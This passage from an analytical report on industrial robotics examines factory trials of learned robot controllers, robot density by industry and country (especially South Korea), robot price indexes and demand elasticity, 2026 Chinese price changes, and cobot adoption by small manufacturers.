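In a run of 5 hours and 10 minutes on a live line in the company's own factory, Neuromeka's cable station completed 322 of 324 cable insertions and solderings (99.4%) on 108 motors. The two failures affected one or two motors, so 98 or 99% of the motors had none. The robot took 159 seconds per motor, against 141 for experienced workers, but it needed a person only every 12 to 15 minutes, so the worker could run another machine and test finished motors in between. Neuromeka estimates that this would raise output by 81 to 99% at that production stage but by only about 5% for the whole process, because each motor takes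 53 minutes to make in all.

The engineers needed less than 20 minutes of recorded data for each task. This was enough because they used learning only where parts varied, and used a conventional program for the sequence of steps and the routine movements. A worker also loaded the cables into a holder. When the engineers trained a large general-purpose robot model, π0.5, on the same data, it did worse at inserting cables than both their own system and a conventional vision program. The robot worked without a fence, but the software that slowed it when people approached was a prototype without safety certification.

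Siemens tried the general-purpose approach at its factory in Erlangen, Germany. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers trained the π0.5 model to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and tuck it into a cardboard box. They recorded 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours' worth. They still had to prepare the surroundings as they would for a conventional robot, adding lights and fixtures for the box and the bin. People normally shake the bag so that its contents settle, but the engineers dropped that step because the model had no memory and handled repetitive motions badly.

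The results "did not meet expectations". In 65% of the failures, some of the bag's contents ended up on top of the product, and in 23% the robot took several bags at once. The paper gives no overall success rate, but its percentages fit 13 failures among about 30 bags in each of the last two trials, or a success rate of around 57%. They would also fit 26 failures, but that seems less likely because the model had to reach 70% on easier versions of the task before the team moved on.

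Amazon has much more experience with varied objects. It owns over a million robots, but only a few thousand are arms that grasp goods or packages, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese business report. One of them, Vulcan, reaches into the high and low compartments of crowded shelves. Between January and March 2025, it got the item out in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 90.9%. Before those attempts, the system had passed about 19.4% of requests to people because it could not plan how to do them. If both figures cover the same period and requests, Vulcan retrieved about 73% of the items requested. A failure can also take up more than a worker's time, since the whole shelf may have to make another trip.

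Learning has also brought smaller gains at Amazon, where an arm called Robin picks packages from a pile. A learned method of choosing the next grasp raised its success rate from 92.28% to 93.73%, which cut failures by about a fifth. Amazon expects to more than double its number of arms in 2026. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented a new Amazon system of several coordinated arms in October 2025, but according to a note added in February 2026, the company no longer uses it in its operations.

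Chinese companies report better figures for narrower jobs. In one trial at an electronics manufacturer, a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to its maker. If that count is right, the true error rate was probably below about one in 760. On another line, the G2 cut the time to tap holes in seat-belt parts from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. These jobs involve rigid parts at fixed stations, much like the work robots did before. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that humanoid robots still could not run an entire production flow without people.

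High success rates at individual stations are not enough to make a factory automatic. A station that handles a part every 15 seconds and succeeds 97% of the time fails about once every eight minutes. If a product passes through 20 stations that each succeed 99% of the time, only 82% of products get through without a failure.

The newest general models are probably better than those that Siemens and Neuromeka tested. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review by the group Grid Robotics, reports that within weeks of the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, general-purpose models matched or beat specially trained controllers on many robot benchmarks. These results suggest that adapting a robot to a new task could take much less data, but the benchmarks don't measure whether the robot can keep up with a production line for months.

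### Cost or capability?

A rival explanation is that robots could have done much more, but cost and organisation kept them confined. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (Sanneman, Fourie and Shah, 2020) found support for this in interviews with robot makers, manufacturers and research institutes in Germany, France and Italy. One large integrator said that robots were now inexpensive but integrating them was still expensive. Even small changes to a line could mean calling the integrator back, and robot makers had no common programming language or interface. Many small firms could not justify the expense for short production runs. Resistance from workers seemed to matter little. But the interviews also revealed technical limits, as robots were still far worse than people at gripping objects and picking them from bins, and their sensors were not robust enough for many factories.

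Car makers use robots to weld bodies and people to do most of the final assembly. Both kinds of work happen within the same company, with the same capital, wages and access to integrators, so the difference must come from the tasks rather than from cost per worker or poor organisation. For small manufacturers, the obstacle may instead be volume. A robot can weld a rigid bracket as well for them as for a car maker, but they may not make enough brackets to pay for the cell.

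The explanations also overlap, because part of the integration cost is for equipment that makes up for what the robot cannot do. Kim and colleagues note that better 3D cameras might have helped the conventional system with their cables, but are usually expensive. A more capable robot would need less of this equipment.

Other costs would remain even if a learned controller made fixtures unnecessary. Neuromeka's engineers needed only minutes of data for each task, but they spent over a year on development and integration at the site. In the vendor's breakdown, controls, integration and programming make up 25 to 35% of a cell's cost, while fixtures and the equipment that presents parts make up 10 to 15%. A controller that eliminated the fixtures and that equipment but took as long to integrate would therefore make the cell at most 15% cheaper.

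## The industries and countries that use the most robots

Makers of cars and electronics bought 47% of the industrial robots installed in 2024. Countries where these industries employ many people tend to have a high robot density, so a country's density reflects what it makes as well as how willing its manufacturers are to automate. South Korea has by far the highest density, more than twice Germany's, and its mix of industries explains only part of that lead.

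### Installations by industry and application

Electronics makers installed slightly more robots than car makers in 2024, according to Müller. The two industries have switched places several times in recent years. The table compares 2024 with 2022, when total installations were only 2% higher than in 2024.

| Customer industry | Installed in 2022 | Installed in 2024 | Share in 2024 | Change since 2022 |
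|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical and electronics | 156,920 | 128,899 | 24% | −18% |
| Cars | 136,112 | 126,088 | 23% | −7% |
| Metal and machinery | 66,115 | 88,777 | 16% | +34% |
| Plastics and chemicals | 23,540 | 26,491 | 5% | +13% |
| Food and drink | 15,107 | 20,792 | 4% | +38% |
| All other industries | 60,997 | 77,752 | 14% | +27% |
| Unspecified | 94,155 | 73,277 | 14% | −22% |

Among robots with a known customer industry, the combined share bought by the car and electronics industries fell from 64% to 54% between 2022 and 2024. Some of this fall could be due to better reporting, because suppliers identified the customer's industry more often in 2024. But the other known industries bought about 48,000 more robots in 2024 than in 2022, while the number with no specified industry fell by only 21,000. Even if that entire drop came from robots newly attributed to these other industries,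 it would explain less than half of their growth.

The most common use of industrial robots is handling, which includes moving parts between stations, loading machines and packing goods. It made up 48% of installations in 2022, according to IFR's *World Robotics 2023*. Welding, the main job of the early car-plant robots, came second with about a sixth. Almost every kind of factory needs handling, which helps explain how robots could spread beyond car plants.

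Shares for the 1980s are hard to compare with these because the IFR's database goes back to 1993 at the earliest, and earlier national counts used different definitions. In the United States, car makers were the dominant customers, and the slump after 1985 followed cuts in General Motors' orders. Under Japan's wider definition of a robot, electronics makers there were already buying on a similar scale to car makers.

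The car industry's share of new robots has declined. By the IFR's count at the time, car makers took about 43% of new robots in 2014 and electronics makers about 21%. The car share fell to 21% in 2020, then recovered slightly. Car makers' purchases still grew by roughly a quarter over the decade as a whole, while total purchases more than doubled.

The operational stock of robots changes more slowly than sales. In *One Million Robots Work in Car Industry Worldwide* (2023), the IFR counted about a million robots in the car industry at the end of 2021, a little under 30% of the world's stock. That was higher than the industry's share of that year's sales, because the stock still included robots bought when car makers dominated the market.

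Electronics makers installed more robots than car makers worldwide in 2024 only because of China. Chinese electronics makers installed 96,400 robots in 2025, car makers 78,900 and the metal and machinery industry 78,700, according to Xinhua. The growth rates in the same report imply that China installed about 83,000 of the 129,000 robots that went to electronics makers in 2024, but only about 57,000 of the 126,000 that went to car makers. Outside China, car makers installed about 69,000 robots that year and electronics makers about 46,000.

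The car industry accounts for an even larger share of new robots in North America. American car makers installed 13,500 of the country's 38,000 new robots in 2025, according to preliminary figures in The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026). The food, metal and machinery, and electronics industries installed about 3,000 each. In 2024 the car industry installed 47% of new robots in Canada and 63% in Mexico, according to an earlier Robot Report article.

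### Why car and electronics makers buy so many

The car and electronics industries both make many copies of the same product. In the invented example in the previous section, a robot cell paid for itself after 500,000 parts. A car model that sells 200,000 a year reaches that number in two and a half years, and a popular phone can reach it in days.

The work also suits machines. A car body has several thousand spot welds, and the welding gun is heavy enough to tire a person quickly. Electronics makers need precision and cleanliness more than strength, and people shed dust in chip factories. The glass sheets for large display panels can be over two metres wide and less than a millimetre thick, which makes them impractical to carry by hand. In both industries most parts are rigid and arrive in known positions, which avoids much of the variation that makes other tasks hard for robots.

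A few hundred robots are also a modest part of the budget for a new car model, which can cost more than a billion dollars to develop and bring into production. Large manufacturers also employ engineers who can specify a robot cell and keep it running. Müller writes that smaller firms often use no robots because they lack these skills.

Car makers regularly replace their models, and each change is a chance to automate. Adding robots then costs less than adding them to a line that is running well, because the company already has to stop the line, buy new fixtures and do much of the engineering work. Existing robot arms can often stay, with new programs and tools.

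The same cycle makes demand uneven. Electronics makers bought 20% fewer robots in 2023 than in 2022. Brazil's car industry installed almost 2,100 robots in 2025, about three times as many as the year before, and IFR thinks investments by Chinese car makers were the most likely reason. That increase was larger than the growth of Brazil's whole robot market, so installations in its other industries must have fallen. In a country with a few large plants, one or two good years are weak evidence of the long-run speed of adoption.

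### Robot density by country

The 2024 ranking comes from IFR, and the newer figures come from its autumn 2026 edition, as reported in Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026). All figures are for industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees.

| Country or region | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 | 1,066 | −13% |
| Singapore | 818 | 873 | +7% |
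| Germany | 449 | 469 | +4% |
| Japan | 446 | 452 | +1% |
| Sweden | 377 | 392 | +4% |
| Denmark | 329 | 352 | +7% |
| United States | 307 | 323 | +5% |
| European Union | 231 | 240 | +4% |
| China | 166 | 193 | +16% |
| World | 132 | 152 | +15% |

Some of these changes probably come from changes in the data. The world average rose by 15%, but the world's robot stock grew by only 9%. If both figures covered the same countries and used the same employment statistics, manufacturing employment must have fallen by about 5% in a year, which is unlikely. The 2024 average had already changed from the 177 Müller first reported, after the IFR adopted new Chinese employment data that cut China's density from 567 to 166.

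Singapore's robot density is high in large part because the country is small. It has few manufacturing workers, so a fairly small number of robots produces a high density, and a handful of large electronics plants can change the national figure. China has over 40% of the world's robots but only the 19th-highest density, because its manufacturing workforce is also enormous.

### South Korea's lead

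South Korea's robot density grew by an average of 7% a year between 2019 and 2024, although annual installations stayed at around 31,000. The published figures can be used to estimate roughly how much of this growth came from additional robots and how much from changes in employment.

South Korea had 8.4% of the world's robots at the end of 2024, according to IFR (2025), or about 392,000, up from about 324,000 at the end of 2019. The stock grew while purchases stayed flat because the robots that left the count under the 12-year rule were bought from 2008 to 2012, when South Korea was buying fewer.

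| End of year | Robots | Density | Implied manufacturing employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 324,000 | 870 | 3.7 million |
| 2024 | 392,000 | 1,220 | 3.2 million |
| 2025 | about 400,000 | 1,066 | about 3.75 million |

The stock of robots grew by 21% between 2019 and 2024 while density grew by 40%, which implies that manufacturing employment fell by 14%. But factories had just installed another 30,000 robots, so the stock cannot have fallen much by 2025, and the density for that year therefore implies that employment rose by more than half a million workers in a single year.

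The most likely explanation is that the IFR used a low employment figure for 2024 and later replaced it. The IFR often makes such revisions, but it did not explain the drop when it announced the new density. If the 2025 workforce figure is also about right for 2024, density in 2024 was closer to 1,050 than to 1,220. Density would then have risen by about 23% from 2019 to 2025, almost exactly as much as the robot stock, and falling employment would not have contributed to the increase.

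The growth from old purchasing patterns is also ending. Six years of installations at 31,000 a year account for 186,000 robots in the 2024 stock, so the other 206,000 must date from 2013 to 2018, an average of more than 34,000 a year. If installations stay at 31,000 a year, they will not fully replace those older robots as they leave the count, and the stock will shrink to about 372,000 by the end of 2030. New car-industry investments, which the IFR expects to take effect in 2027 and 2028, could prevent this.

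Even at 1,066, South Korea is far ahead of every other large manufacturing country. The IFR attributes this lead to the country's electronics and car industries, the two largest customers for robots. The electronics makers specialise in memory chips and displays, which need a lot of automated handling. Large family-controlled business groups such as Samsung, Hyundai, SK and LG dominate both industries. They can pay for whole automated plants, and one engineering team can reuse its work across many production lines.

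South Korea has a rapidly ageing population, and its manufacturing wages have risen a great deal since the 1980s. Both give companies a reason to replace workers with robots or to manage without new hires. Strong unions at the large car makers may add to that incentive by making labor more expensive and dismissals harder, though they can also slow the introduction of new machines.

Tax incentives probably had a smaller effect. South Korea let companies deduct 3 to 7% of their spending on automation equipment from their tax bills, depending on company size, and in 2017 the government decided to cut the rate by up to two percentage points. Even if each 1% fall in price raised purchases by 3%, a 7% discount would increase them by only about a fifth, which is too little to explain why South Korea's robot density is more than twice Germany's.

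South Korea's factories reached the highest robot density in the world while relying heavily on foreign technology, so a strong domestic robot industry does not explain their density either. The country makes only about 44% of its core robot components at home. In October 2026 the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade gave its makers of manufacturing robots 72.9 points for competitiveness, the lowest score among six countries, while Japan came first with 95.5, according to NewsTomato's *로봇 강국 '민낯'…쓰는 건 '1등', 경쟁력은 '꼴찌'* (2026).

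Most of these explanations also apply to Japan, which has large electronics and car industries, big business groups, high labor costs and an even older population. Yet its robot density is less than half of South Korea's. Japan's many small manufacturers may account for part of the difference, as may the different methods used to produce the two countries' robot stock figures, but nobody has shown how much each factor contributes. The usual reasons given for South Korea's lead explain its high density better than they explain the size of its gap with Japan.

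### How industrial mix changes the average

A country's robot density is the average of the densities in its industries, weighted by the share of workers in each:

density = (share of workers in industry 1 × density in industry 1) + (share in industry 2 × density in industry 2) + …

Suppose each industry uses the same number of robots per worker in two invented countries, Northland and Southland. Northland makes more cars and electronics, while Southland makes more clothes, furniture and food.

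| Industry | Robots per 10,000 workers in both countries | Northland's workers | Southland's workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1,400 | 12% | 3% |
| Electronics | 700 | 20% | 5% |
| Metal and machinery | 200 | 23% | 22% |
| Everything else | 50 | 45% | 70% |
| **National density** | | **377** | **156** |

Northland's robot density is 2.4 times Southland's because the two countries make different things. Car makers are equally automated in both countries, and so are furniture makers. A government in Southland that saw only the national figures might wrongly conclude that its companies were afraid of robots, and subsidise robots as a result.

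Changes in a country's mix of industries can also change its average robot density over time. Suppose Southland has a million manufacturing workers and 15,600 robots, and half of the "everything else" industries move abroad with their robots. The country loses 350,000 workers but only 1,750 robots. Its density rises 37%, from 156 to 213 robots per 10,000 workers, even though it has 11% fewer robots. Rich countries that lost their clothing and furniture industries would have seen some increase in density without installing any robots.

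Researchers can remove the effect of industry mix by calculating what each country's robot density would be if all countries had the same share of workers in each industry. This requires reliable robot counts by industry, which are difficult to get because many robots are recorded without a specified industry. The problem is worst for small countries and early years.

Sweden has 392 robots per 10,000 workers and Finland has 183, according to Evertiq, although wages are fairly similar in the two countries and Finland's population is older. The mix of industries probably explains much of the gap, since Sweden has large car and truck makers while Finland is stronger in paper, ships and heavy machinery. But Denmark has 352 robots per 10,000 workers with almost no car production. Its robots work largely in food, metal and plastics factories, so a country can reach a high density without either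 of the two leading industries.

### Wages and ageing

If high wages encourage companies to buy robots, countries with higher wages should have a higher robot density, meaning more robots per worker. In Tani's data for 1984, wages predicted robot density well only when the United States was left out, and later evidence is also mixed.

In *Which Nations Really Lead in Industrial Robot Adoption?*, Atkinson (2018) estimated how many robots each country would have if adoption depended only on manufacturing pay. South Korea had more than twice the predicted number, and the United States had about half. His method attributes any difference that pay doesn't explain to a country's enthusiasm for robots, even though some of it comes from the country's mix of industries. A country that makes computer chips will appear more enthusiastic than one that makes food, even if both automate every job that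 is profitable to automate.

Wages still help explain some differences between countries. Mexico's robot market depends heavily on cars, but the country had only 62 robots per 10,000 workers in 2024, a fifth of the American figure, and cheap labor is an obvious reason. But Slovenia, a small country with an important car industry, had 315, slightly more than the United States, despite having much lower wages.

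*Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) makes the best-known case that ageing leads countries to adopt more robots. It argues that middle-aged workers do a large share of manual production work, so companies automate when these workers become scarce. Across countries, a 10-percentage-point increase in the ratio of people over 55 to people aged 21 to 55 was associated with adding about 0.9 more robots per thousand industrial workers between 1993 and 2014, when countries added about 3 on average. Differences in ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the variation between countries in robot adoption.

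Rich countries tend to be both older and more automated, so a simple correlation between ageing and robot use could mislead. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore also predicted ageing from birth rates decades earlier, which later robot purchases could not have affected, and still found the relationship. Within the United States, where national policy is the same, they also found more robot-related activity in areas that were ageing faster. So ageing probably causes some automation, although past birth rates may also be linked to a region's wealth or industries.

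The estimated effect of ageing is small compared with South Korea's lead in robot use. Even if South Korea's ratio had risen by 50 percentage points, the estimate would imply only about 45 more robots per 10,000 workers, while its lead over Germany was about 600 in 2025. The two measures cover somewhat different groups of workers and years, but not different enough to account for the difference between 45 and 600. Ageing may still have a larger effect in industries that already have tasks suited to robots, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory predicts. If so, adding up separate contributions from ageing and industrial mix would leave out their interaction.

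### Saturation in car making

Comparing robot densities within one industry removes much of the effect of countries' different mixes of industries. The car industry is the best one for estimating an upper limit on robot density, because it has used robots the longest and has good reasons to buy them. In 2021 South Korea had 2,867 robots per 10,000 car workers, Germany 1,500, the United States 1,457 and Japan 1,422, according to the IFR's release on car-industry robots. That is about one robot for every 3.5 workers in South Korea and one for every seven in the other three countries.

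In 2021, South Korea had about 3.6 times as many robots per worker as the United States across all manufacturing, but only twice as many in car making. Industrial mix and other differences between sectors could explain much of the national gap, but not the gap within car making.

If car making were saturated with robots, companies would buy them mainly to replace old ones or equip new plants, and the number of robots per worker would stay flat even when wages rose or robots became cheaper. Japan comes closest to this pattern, with about 1,410 robots per 10,000 car workers in 2014 and almost the same number in 2021. Over the same period, the number rose by roughly 30% in Germany and the United States, from around 1,150 in each. The three countries seem to have converged, which could mean they were approaching a common limit.

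A hard technical limit at 1,500 is unlikely, because South Korea's figure is much higher. The comparison is imperfect. "Car making" includes parts suppliers as well as assembly plants, and a country with many small suppliers will have a lower density. Companies that use subcontracted workers may also report fewer employees than work on their lines. These differences could explain some of the twofold gap, but probably not all of it.

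World sales don't show saturation yet either. Car makers' purchases grew by 5% a year between 2019 and 2024, more slowly than those of electronics makers (8%) or the metal and machinery industry (12%). If car makers kept buying 126,000 robots a year and each robot was counted for 12 years, their stock would eventually reach about 1.5 million, about 50% more than in 2021. Much of that growth would be in China, where car makers' installations rose by 38% in 2025.

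Saturation is easier to see task by task. Modern car plants have few manual body welds left to automate, but the whole industry could use more robots if they could do final assembly. Car makers would probably install most of these robots when they changed models. If a company re-equips each line every seven years, converting all its lines would take seven years after the robots were ready, even if it chose them every time.

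## Robot prices and the cost of an installed system

The average price of an industrial robot roughly halved in the United States and Germany between 1990 and 2019, and fell by about three quarters after inflation. Robots also became faster and more precise. By the IFR's measure, a robot in 2005 cost less than a quarter of what an equally capable one would have cost in 1990. Robot purchases grew less than such a fall would suggest, partly because the arm is only about a third of the cost of a working installation.

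### Average prices

The simplest measure of robot prices is the total value of robots sold in a country in a year divided by the number sold. Jurkat and colleagues calculated these averages from decades of IFR reports. The averages cover the robot but not the software and equipment around it.

| Country or region | First year | 2019 | Change per year, current dollars | Change per year, after US inflation |
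|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | $112,000 (1990) | $53,000 | −2.6% | −4.8% |
| Germany | $99,000 (1990) | $50,000 | −2.4% | −4.6% |
| South Korea | $39,000 (1993) | $22,000 | −2.2% | −4.4% |
| China | $51,000 (2007) | $32,000 | −3.9% | −5.5% |

The North American figures are mostly for the United States, and the Chinese ones are the IFR's own estimates.

Most of the fall in robot prices came early. In North America, the average price dropped by 4.1% a year from 1990 to 2005 but by only 0.9% a year from 2005 to 2019, not adjusted for inflation. German buyers paid about $47,000 per robot in 2001, slightly less than in 2019, but the euro was unusually weak in 2001, which lowers that year's price in dollars.

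A country's average robot price can also change a lot even if the price of each robot stays the same. Italy's average rose from $66,000 in 2001 to $173,000 in 2008, which must largely reflect exchange rates and a change in the kinds of robots that Italian factories bought. *Measuring Robot Quality* (Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues, 2021) found that, in Japanese sales data, robots for measurement and inspection cost about 12 times as much as robots for tightening screws.

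The world average robot price in 2024 was about $31,000. This is the $16.7 billion market value in the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) divided by 542,076 robots, assuming the value refers to 2024. The average is not comparable with the national figures because China, where robots are cheap, bought more than half of that year's robots. If one country pays $50,000 per robot and another pays $30,000, raising the second country's share of purchases from 30 to 55% lowers the average from $44,000 to $39,000, although neither country pays less per robot.

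### The quality-adjusted index

The IFR published a price index for 1990 to 2005 that adjusts for improvements in robot quality. Each year, five multinational manufacturers reported the list prices and technical characteristics of two clearly defined models.

The IFR divided the robot into three parts: the controller (weighted 20%), mechanical parts that improve over time, such as arms and drives (40%), and parts that stay the same, such as casings (40%). For the controller, it used American producer prices for computers. For the improving mechanical parts, it tracked precision and speed (30% each) and payload and reach (20% each), and assumed that costs rise in proportion to each improvement. Under this rule, doubling the speed makes the improving parts 30% more expensive, which adds 12% to the price of the whole robot (0.3 × 0.4).

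The IFR added these mark-ups to past prices to estimate what a robot with the abilities of 2005 would have cost in earlier years. If a typical robot cost $100,000 in 1990, the 46.5% fall in list prices over the next 15 years brought the price to $53,500 in 2005. The IFR's quality-adjusted price index fell from 100 to 22 over the same period, which implies that the 2005 robot would have cost about $242,000 in 1990, a mark-up of 142%. List prices fell by 4.1% a year and quality-adjusted prices by 9.6%.

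Doubling all four mechanical characteristics would add only 40% to the price, so much of the 142% probably came from the falling price of computers. More computing power is useful to a factory, but ten times as much does not let a robot weld ten times as many car bodies. If this reading is right, the index greatly overstates how much cheaper a given amount of factory work became.

Jurkat and colleagues also object that a price index normally holds quality constant and measures what a replacement would cost today, while this one estimates what today's robot would have cost in the past. Nobody could buy a 2005 robot in 1990. A factory that needed only 1990 performance but had to buy a newer model saved 46.5%, not 78%. List prices may also differ from what large customers pay, and ten models are a small sample.

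The index's omission of reliability works in the other direction. *Robot investments surge to record levels* (2005), a summary of UN and IFR data, reports that the average time between failures increased by more than 200% between 1990 and 2004. The IFR stopped producing the index after 2005 because it took too much effort and raised confidentiality problems with company data.

Two editions of the IFR's survey give different price declines because of exchange rates. *World survey reports boom in robot investment* (2001) put the 1999 price at one fifth of the cost of an equivalent robot in 1990, while the later edition put the 2005 price at "less than a quarter". The first figure matches the American index at each year's exchange rates, which was 19.7 in 1999 and 17.0 in 2005. The second matches the index at the fixed rates of 1990, which was 28.0 in 1999 and 22.1 in 2005. Prices fell between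 1999 and 2005 in both series. The first series is lower because about 90% of robot makers were European or Japanese, so a strong dollar made their robots cheaper for Americans.

The Bank of Japan's own quality-adjusted index for industrial robots shows a much smaller fall. In the chart that Fujiwara and colleagues reproduce, the index declines from 1990 to 2010, more slowly in the second decade, and then stays almost flat. It never drops below half its 1990 level. The Bank hasn't published how it adjusts robot prices, but for the broader group of machinery that includes robots, it mostly compares old and new products directly or asks the makers what an improvement cost them. If it treats robots the same way, extra computing power that costs the maker nothing would have little effect on the index, which may explain much of the difference from the IFR's figures.

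Fujiwara and colleagues also estimated robot quality by dividing ordinary Japanese robot prices by the Bank's index. They found that quality per robot rose or levelled off in the 2000s and fell in the 2010s, when its annual growth was about 3 percentage points lower. They could not remove the effect of shifts between individual models, so part of the decline may only mean that factories bought simpler robots.

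### The cost of everything else

By 2001, robots commonly paid for themselves in one to two years and lasted 12 to 16 years, according to *World survey reports boom in robot investment*. Despite these high returns, the stock of robots outside Japan was growing by only about 8% a year, and Japan's was shrinking. The payback times presumably came from projects that factories chose to carry out, so they are a poor guide to those they rejected.

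The price series also leave out most of what a buyer pays. The IFR puts the robot at roughly a third of the whole system's cost, close to the share in the vendor's guide quoted earlier. The rest covers controls, integration, programming, fixtures, feeders, and items such as the gripper and safety equipment.

If only the arm gets cheaper, the total cost falls by the percentage fall in the arm's price multiplied by the arm's share of the total. Halving the price of an arm that makes up a third of the cost cuts the total by a sixth. The table shows this for a hypothetical system that costs $150,000.

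| Change | Arm | Everything else | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 | – |
| Arm at half price | $25,000 | $100,000 | $125,000 | 17% |
| Free arm | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 33% |
| Everything else at half price | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | 33% |

It is therefore more important to know whether the other costs also fell than to know the exact price of the arm, but the evidence on this is limited. If the arm was a third of the cost in 1990 and only the arm became cheaper, the fall in North American prices would have cut the total by 18% by 2019 and reduced the arm's share to 19%. The IFR was still using one third when Jurkat and colleagues wrote in 2021, which suggests that other costs had fallen at a similar pace. But one third is a rule of thumb and may never have been precise enough to support that conclusion.

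The Boston Consulting Group, quoted in The Robot Report, estimated that the total cost of owning and operating an advanced robotic spot welder fell from $182,000 in 2005 to $133,000 in 2014, a drop of 27%, or 3.4% a year. It forecast a further fall of 22% by 2025. The average price of a robot in North America fell by only $2,000 between 2005 and 2014, from $60,000 to $58,000. Spot-welding arms may have become cheaper faster than the average robot, but unless they became almost free, much of the $49,000 saving must have come from other equipment, engineering or running costs. In 2026 the IFR wrote that easier programming and integration were reducing the cost of deployment, but it did not say by how much.

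### How buyers respond to cheaper robots

The most detailed estimate of robot prices comes from Japan. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022), in *Robots and Employment*, digitised the Japan Robot Association's survey tables for 1978 to 2017, which give the number and value of robots shipped, by task and by customer industry. They divided value by number to get an average price for each kind of robot.

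Their method relies on the fact that industries buy different kinds. In 1982, assembly robots made up 76% of the electrical machinery industry's spending on robots, while welding robots made up 46% of the transport machinery industry's. Welding robots then fell in price much more than assembly robots, so car makers saw a larger drop in the price of the robots they needed. Adachi and colleagues calculated a price index for each of 13 industries, using its initial mix of robots as weights, and took averages over eight five-year periods. They then estimated

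ln(robots) = β × ln(price) + industry effect + period effect + controls

The industry effect removes lasting differences between industries, and the period effect removes changes common to all of them, such as a recession. The controls cover the make-up of the workforce, imports and production abroad, and investment in other technology. The coefficient β is the elasticity, the percentage change in the number of robots that goes with a 1% change in price.

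The estimated price elasticity of robot use was −1.54, so a 1% lower price was associated with 1.54% more robots in use. If the relationship held for large changes, halving the price would almost triple the number of robots, since 2 to the power 1.54 is 2.9. With a standard error of 0.29, the true value could plausibly be between about −1 and −2.1. A 1% lower price was also associated with 0.44% more employment, apparently because cheaper production let industries sell more.

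Adachi and colleagues treat price partly as a stand-in for technical progress. Cheaper robots were often also more capable, so some of the extra purchases may have been for tasks that robots could not do before. A price cut without better machines might have had less effect. The calculation also uses the number of robots twice, once as the quantity to explain and once to work out the price. If a maker reports too many units, the quantity looks too high and the price too low, which creates a negative relationship where none exists. To guard against related problems, they repeated the analysis with prices paid by other industries and with export prices, but their main results include these checks for employment and not for the number of robots.

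The largest uncertainty is the cost of the rest of the system, because the data contain only the price of the arm. Adachi and colleagues assume that the cost of integration and other equipment fell at a similar pace. If that is right, 1.54 is effectively the response to the price of a whole system. Halving the price of the arm alone would then cut the total by a sixth and raise the number of robots by about 32%, far less than tripling it. If the other costs did not fall at all, the response to the total cost would have to be three times as large, about 4.6, which is hard to believe.

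The estimate greatly overpredicts the growth in robots when applied to the IFR's quality-adjusted price index, which fell by 57% between 1993 and 2004 at fixed exchange rates. With an elasticity of 1.54, the number of robots worldwide should have grown to 3.7 times its 1993 level, but it rose by only 39%. The index without quality adjustment fell by 26%, which implies a 60% increase, much closer to the actual one. Japan's slump explains part of the shortfall. Many buyers also probably had little use for the extra quality, or at least valued it less than the IFR did in its adjustment.

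Even if the elasticity is right, falling prices alone cannot explain the fastest growth in the robot stock. If the price of whole systems fell by 3% a year after inflation, the stock would grow by just under 5% a year as a result. If only the price of the arm fell by 3%, the stock would grow by 1.6% a year. Robot prices in China fell by 5.5% a year, and the same fall in the price of whole systems would increase the stock by about 9% a year, still less than the 13% a year by which the world's stock grew in the late 2010s.

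### Chinese price cuts and the increases of 2026

Competition in China pushed prices down until some makers earned almost nothing on their robots. Efort, a listed Chinese robot maker, cut its prices sharply in 2025, partly to win contracts from important customers, according to National Business Daily's *埃夫特年内二度调价* (2026). Its revenue from robots fell about 21%, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell almost 12 percentage points to 5%. The company lost 497 million yuan on revenue of 932 million. Low robot prices contributed to the loss, but a slump in its European integration business caused much of it.

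Several robot makers raised their prices in 2026. Efort raised some prices by 5 to 12% in February and its painting-robot prices by 5 to 8% in July. Inovance, a larger Chinese maker, raised prices by 5 to 15% from March, and the Japanese company Omron raised the price of one type of robot by 25 to 50%, according to Phoenix Weekly's *机器人“价格战”，快要打不动了* (2026). When Efort announced its first increase, it said that copper prices had risen by more than 38% since early 2025, aluminium prices by more than 25% and memory chip prices by about 300%. At the end of November, the automation supplier INVT announced increases of 3 to 20% on some products from January 2027, Yicai reported.

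These increases add little to the cost of a complete system. If the arm is a third of that cost, a 10% rise in its price adds about 3%. The increases also follow deep cuts, so some buyers may still be paying less than they did two years earlier. But the rises interrupt the long decline in robot prices and show that those prices depend on metals and chips that other industries also need.

Some components kept getting cheaper. Laifual, a Chinese maker of the precision gears used in robot joints, sold them for an average of 802 yuan in 2023 and 573 yuan in 2025.

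Humanoid robots fell in price much faster. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree dropped by 72%, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025, and in 2026 another company, Noetix, sold a small two-legged model for 9,998 yuan. A components specialist told Phoenix Weekly that 50 to 60% of the price reduction for such cheap models came from makers charging little to gain users and data. The makers also saved money by leaving out precise sensors and using fewer joints, so the prices of the cheapest humanoids are a poor guide to the price of a machine that can work a factory shift.

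## Small manufacturers and collaborative robots

Few American companies use robots, but those that do employ a large share of workers. In *Automation and the Workforce*, Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues (2022) analysed a US government survey of more than 300,000 firms and found that the 2% of firms that used robots between 2016 and 2018 employed 15.7% of workers. In manufacturing, the 8.7% of firms that used robots employed 45.1% of workers.

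In the 1980s, small manufacturers already lagged far behind large ones in adopting robots. Collaborative robots (cobots), arms designed to work near people without a full safety fence, were supposed to close the gap by being cheaper to install and easier to program. By 2023 cobots made up about a tenth of new industrial robots, but there is little evidence that small firms have caught up.

### Robot use by company and plant size

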